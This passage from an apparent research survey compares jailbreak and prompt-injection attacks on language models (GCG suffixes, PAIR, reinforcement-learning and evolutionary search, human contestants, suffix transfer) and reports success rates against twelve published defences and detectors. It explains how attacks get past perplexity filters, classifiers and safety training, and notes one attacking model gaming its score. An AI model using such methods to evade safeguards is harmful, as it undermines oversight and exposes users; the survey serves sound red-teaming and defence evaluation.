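| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
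| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |

On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR. GCG needed 20 times as much on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model, mostly because each step takes 14 times as much computation on the larger model.

Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to attack with PAIR but easier to attack with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used natural-language prompts, which GCG's token sequences don't resemble. If a developer tested with only one of these attacks, their choice of attack would determine whether they concluded that the training had helped or done harm.

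The comparison has a serious weakness, because GCG ran for at most ten steps instead of the usual 500. Each step changes one token, so at least half of the 20-token suffix never changed. Even so, GCG succeeded on 81 per cent of requests to Qwen2.5 3B. Ciosek and colleagues measured 49 per cent for GCG on a model of the same name and size, using the same collection of requests. The search may therefore have contributed little to many of the successes behind the 81 per cent figure.

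The totals also don't fit the stated formula. The judge had 8 billion parameters and typically processed at least 1,800 tokens, which would take about 29 trillion operations for each reply, more than several of the totals in the table. Counting all of the judge's compute would raise PAIR's total by a larger proportion than GCG's and narrow the gap between them.

### When the judge is wrong

In the equal-budget test, an attack counted as successful as soon as the judge flagged any reply as harmful, so a longer attack gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of ten harmless replies 65 per cent of the time.

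*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to measure such mistakes. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, kept the replies that one automated judge had flagged, and had people rate how far each reply complied with the request. By the paper's counts, people considered 5,205 of the flagged replies harmless, or 78 per cent (its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies). Four other automated judges then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

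That accuracy was measured only on hard cases. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge recognises. The first judge removes those 900, and the other judges are tested only on the remaining 100. A judge that gets half of these right is 50 per cent accurate on the labelled sample but 95 per cent accurate overall. The errors still matter, because nearly all reported successes come from replies that a judge has flagged.

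The researchers correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. If a judge counts attack A as successful on 90 of 100 requests with a precision of 20 per cent, and attack B on 50 with a precision of 60 per cent, the corrected figures are 18 and 30, so B is the better attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an actual reversal of this kind for best-of-N, a black-box attack that sends a request up to 10,000 times with random changes to its characters. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards.

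One remedy is to collect several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 20 per cent of flagged replies are harmful and errors are independent, ten flagged replies will include at least one harmful reply 89 per cent of the time. Using several judges helps less, because they often give the same wrong answer.

The risk of misleading the judge is greater when the attack uses the judge's score as its objective, as the REINFORCE version of GCG does. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a harmless one 64 per cent of the time for ordinary GCG and 48 per cent of the time for the REINFORCE version, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some of the REINFORCE version's advantage in earlier tests may therefore come from misleading the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) likewise found that attacks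 using optimised text and long suffixes can substantially inflate a judge's scores.

A judge that misses harmful replies can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies, about half of them harmful. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the harmless replies. They chose Llama Guard, which wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the harmless replies but missed 47 per cent of the harmful ones.

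If Llama Guard independently flagged 7 per cent of all harmless replies, 90 attempts would produce at least one false success 99.9 per cent of the time. PAIR had a success rate of 0 per cent on one Claude model, so the error rate on plain refusals must be far lower. False successes are more likely with a model that partly complies, so a judge that is accurate for one target can give misleading results for another.

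### Readable text and filters

GCG's suffixes are usually strings of unrelated tokens, which a simple filter can detect by their perplexity. For a text of L tokens, perplexity is:

exp( −(1/L) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is higher when a language model gives a text's tokens lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 1/20, for example, the perplexity is 20. Chao and colleagues set their filter to block any prompt with a higher perplexity than all of the original requests. This reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56 to 3 per cent, but PAIR's only from 88 to 81 per cent. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters several copies of the prompt, reduced the success rates to 5 per cent for GCG and 39 per cent for PAIR.

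Neither attack was adaptive, because Chao and colleagues generated all the prompts against undefended models and added the defences afterwards. A white-box attacker can include perplexity in the loss, as GBDA did in 2021, but this makes the search harder. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), Turbal, Metevier and colleagues argue that such methods often gain fluency but become less successful against well-protected models.

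A rewritten prompt may be fluent but request something different from the original. Suppose a chatbot has instructions not to give recipes, and the attacker wants the quantities for a loaf of bread. The attacking model requests a story about a baker, and the chatbot writes one that mentions flour and water but no quantities. A judge that only checks for refusals would count this as a success, even though the attacker didn't get the quantities.

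Turbal and colleagues' attack falls between white-box and black-box methods because it needs the target's token probabilities but not its gradients. A diffusion language model proposes tokens that fit the text on both sides, and the attack uses the target's probabilities to choose among them. Turbal and colleagues report that perplexity filters and guard models detect the resulting prompts less often than those from other methods. Redwood's tool for human attackers similarly combined suggestions with scores.

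### Transfer from open models

An attacker without the target's weights can also run a gradient search on an open model and try the resulting suffix on the closed target, which works only if the suffix transfers between models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from transfer between prompts, where a suffix made for one request also works for another on the same model.

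Early evidence on how well prompts transfer between models was mixed. In Chao and colleagues' test, 57 per cent of the successful GCG prompts made on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4 per cent worked on each of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and none worked on Llama 2 or the two Claude models. PAIR's prompts from Vicuna worked in 52 per cent of attempts on GPT-3.5, 27 per cent on GPT-4 and 25 per cent on Gemini Pro. Chao and colleagues think PAIR's prompts transfer better because they rely on meaning, and different models learn similar meanings from similar training data.

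Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models. They subtracted each model's rate of harmful replies without the suffix from its rate with the suffix, to avoid counting harmful replies the model would have given anyway.

Meade and colleagues made suffixes using the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models as Zou and colleagues. These suffixes had some effect on a few other models, but the average increase in attack success was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Suffixes didn't even transfer reliably between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

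Some of the attacks failed because the search didn't find strong suffixes. Suffixes optimised directly on Llama 2 13B raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 points on average, and a suffix that barely works on its own model is unlikely to work on another. Meade and colleagues therefore claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. The better optimisers of 2026 might find more of them, but a lower loss on one model can also mean that the suffix exploits a quirk of that model.

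In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues reported a success rate of 15 per cent for suffixes transferred to Qwen3 8B. The rate rose over the first few steps of the search and then levelled off, so further computation on the open model didn't raise it. They name two different models as the source of the suffixes. The 15 per cent includes any requests that Qwen3 8B would have answered without a suffix.

The strongest models in 2026 are closed, so an attacker who relies on transfer has to search for adversarial text on a weaker model that may have had different safety training. Transfer is harder against a combined system because the same text has to work on both parts. If the text has a 40 per cent chance of passing an unseen classifier and an independent 15 per cent chance of working on the generator behind it, it has only a 6 per cent chance of working on the whole system.

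### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the largest comparison of attack families against defended systems. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of whose designers had reported near-zero attack success rates. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that a model reads while working for somebody else.

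All the attacks repeat four steps: propose a text, score it, select the best and update the method for proposing more. The gradient attack was GCG as originally published. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed a text, received the reply and a score, and revised the text over five rounds. After 32 sessions per case, a training step changed the attacking model's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. For several defences, the scores included the target's token probabilities, so the attack needed more than the written replies.

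In *RL-ATTACK*, too, the trained attacker consistently beat an untrained one on generative models. The trained attacker also beat a strong optimisation-based method in four of six settings.

The third kind of attack was an evolutionary search, which kept a pool of texts, gave some of them to a language model with their results, and asked for improved versions. The pool kept only the best text of each length and type, so that it didn't fill up with near-copies. Each search could make up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, because they thought scoring texts only as successes or failures would reduce the method to random search. However, work from 2026 found that yes-or-no feedback can be enough to get past deployed classifiers.

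The fourth kind of attack came from more than 500 people in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the target's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

The table lists the main automated results. For the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested with several models, it gives the result with Gemini 2.5 Pro unless it names another model.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
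|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks trusted text | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | search | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | safety training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training on injections | reinforcement learning | 100% |
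| MetaSecAlign 70B | training on injections | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | detector | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | detector | search | 94% |
| Model Armor | detector | search | 90% |
| PIGuard | detector | search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | hidden test task | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON, Llama 3.3 70B | compares two runs | search | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

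The results for the four detectors are the most relevant to combined systems. Each detector checks text separately from the model that acts on it, so the attacker has to get past the detector and still change what the model does. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that one image could do both, using gradients through a merged function. The search here did both with readable text and no gradients. However, it had access to the detector's confidence score as well as its decision, and an outside attacker often cannot see that score.

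PIGuard was the hardest detector to evade, but it also cut the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 per cent, the same drop as with the Protect AI detector. A detector that blocks more harmless text will usually block more attacks too, so its success rate against attacks means little without the share of normal tasks completed.

The success rate also depended on the model behind the detector. Without any defence, the search succeeded in every case against Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 75 per cent of cases against GPT-5 Mini. With detectors, the rates on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 49 to 81 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these figures.

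Errors by automated judges are less of a concern here than in most jailbreak tests, because a program checked whether the model had carried out the hidden instruction in most of the prompt-injection tests, and the team also checked all the attacks by hand. However, their reinforcement-learning attack learned to exploit its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times. This made the model more likely to write that phrase, which raised the score without revealing much about the defence.

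### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues compared the evolutionary search with the human contestants on 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. But the search ran only once per scenario, while up to several hundred people attempted each one. If 100 people each have an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95 per cent.

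Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search did better than the other two. This gap is much smaller than the one between 100 and 69 per cent. People also didn't spend the same effort on every scenario, and several independent runs would probably have helped the search.

A person takes minutes to think through an attempt that a program makes in seconds, but may need fewer attempts. As a group, the contestants used fewer queries than the search to reach the same success rate. A developer who pays for each query might prefer people, while one who has to repeat a test after every change to a model might prefer the search.

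### Are gradient attacks "still unreliable"?

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three kinds of attack, but their experiments offer little support for this. They used a gradient attack against only one defence, RPO, where it succeeded 96 per cent of the time, two percentage points less than reinforcement learning. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, so the results can't be used to rank the four kinds.

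Three of the four detectors are small classifiers descended from BERT, and the fourth is proprietary. Gradients can be very effective against BERT-like classifiers, as GBDA showed in 2021, so the detectors would have been a useful test. But Nasr and colleagues tried only search and human attacks on them, and their results can't show whether gradients would have helped.

Earlier work gives their verdict better support. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B has ranged from 2 to 56 per cent across studies, and Ciosek and colleagues' versions reached at most 5 per cent on Qwen3 4B. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) calls gradient attacks highly effective but notes that they need gradient access and repeated, computationally intensive optimisation.

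*Claudini* weakened the case against gradient attacks in 2026. Its best agent-written optimisers got a 70-billion-parameter model trained against prompt injection to write a preset word in all 50 tests. Nasr and colleagues' search had succeeded in 96 per cent of cases against MetaSecAlign, a model of the same size with the same kind of training. But the search had to make the model carry out an action rather than write one word, so the two figures don't show which attack is stronger.

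Standard GCG could therefore fairly be called unreliable in 2025, but the same was not true of every gradient attack in 2026. Better optimisers still need the model's weights, so only the owner of a closed model can use them on it directly.

### What a failed attack can mean

Each kind of attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the strength of the defence.

| Attack | Access to the target | Usual text | A reason for failure other than a strong defence |
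|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | weights | unrelated tokens | the search got stuck or the gradient was misleading |
| Transfer | ability to send text | as on the source model | the text suited only the source model |
| Rewriting by a model | replies | readable | the attacking model repeated itself |
| Reinforcement learning | replies and a score | readable | early attempts all scored alike |
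| Evolutionary search | replies and a score | readable | the score didn't recognise near misses |
| Human testers | replies | readable | too little time or skill |

PAIR's results depended on the attacking model. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, success on Vicuna fell from 88 to 69 per cent, and Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered. PAIR also did worse in very long conversations, because the attacking model began to repeat itself.

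A reinforcement learning attack can seem to be failing until it finds a first partial success. Against Data Sentinel, the attack's early attempts all received low scores. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked and the attack then improved quickly, so a tester who had stopped before that point would have reported that the defence was robust.

A failed gradient search is easier to investigate than a failed black-box attack. Someone with the weights can compare the predicted effect of a token swap with its true effect, or test the optimiser on a puzzle with a known solution, as Carlini and colleagues did in 2023. Testers who see only refusals have no such direct check and can do little more than try other attacks or run the same ones for longer.
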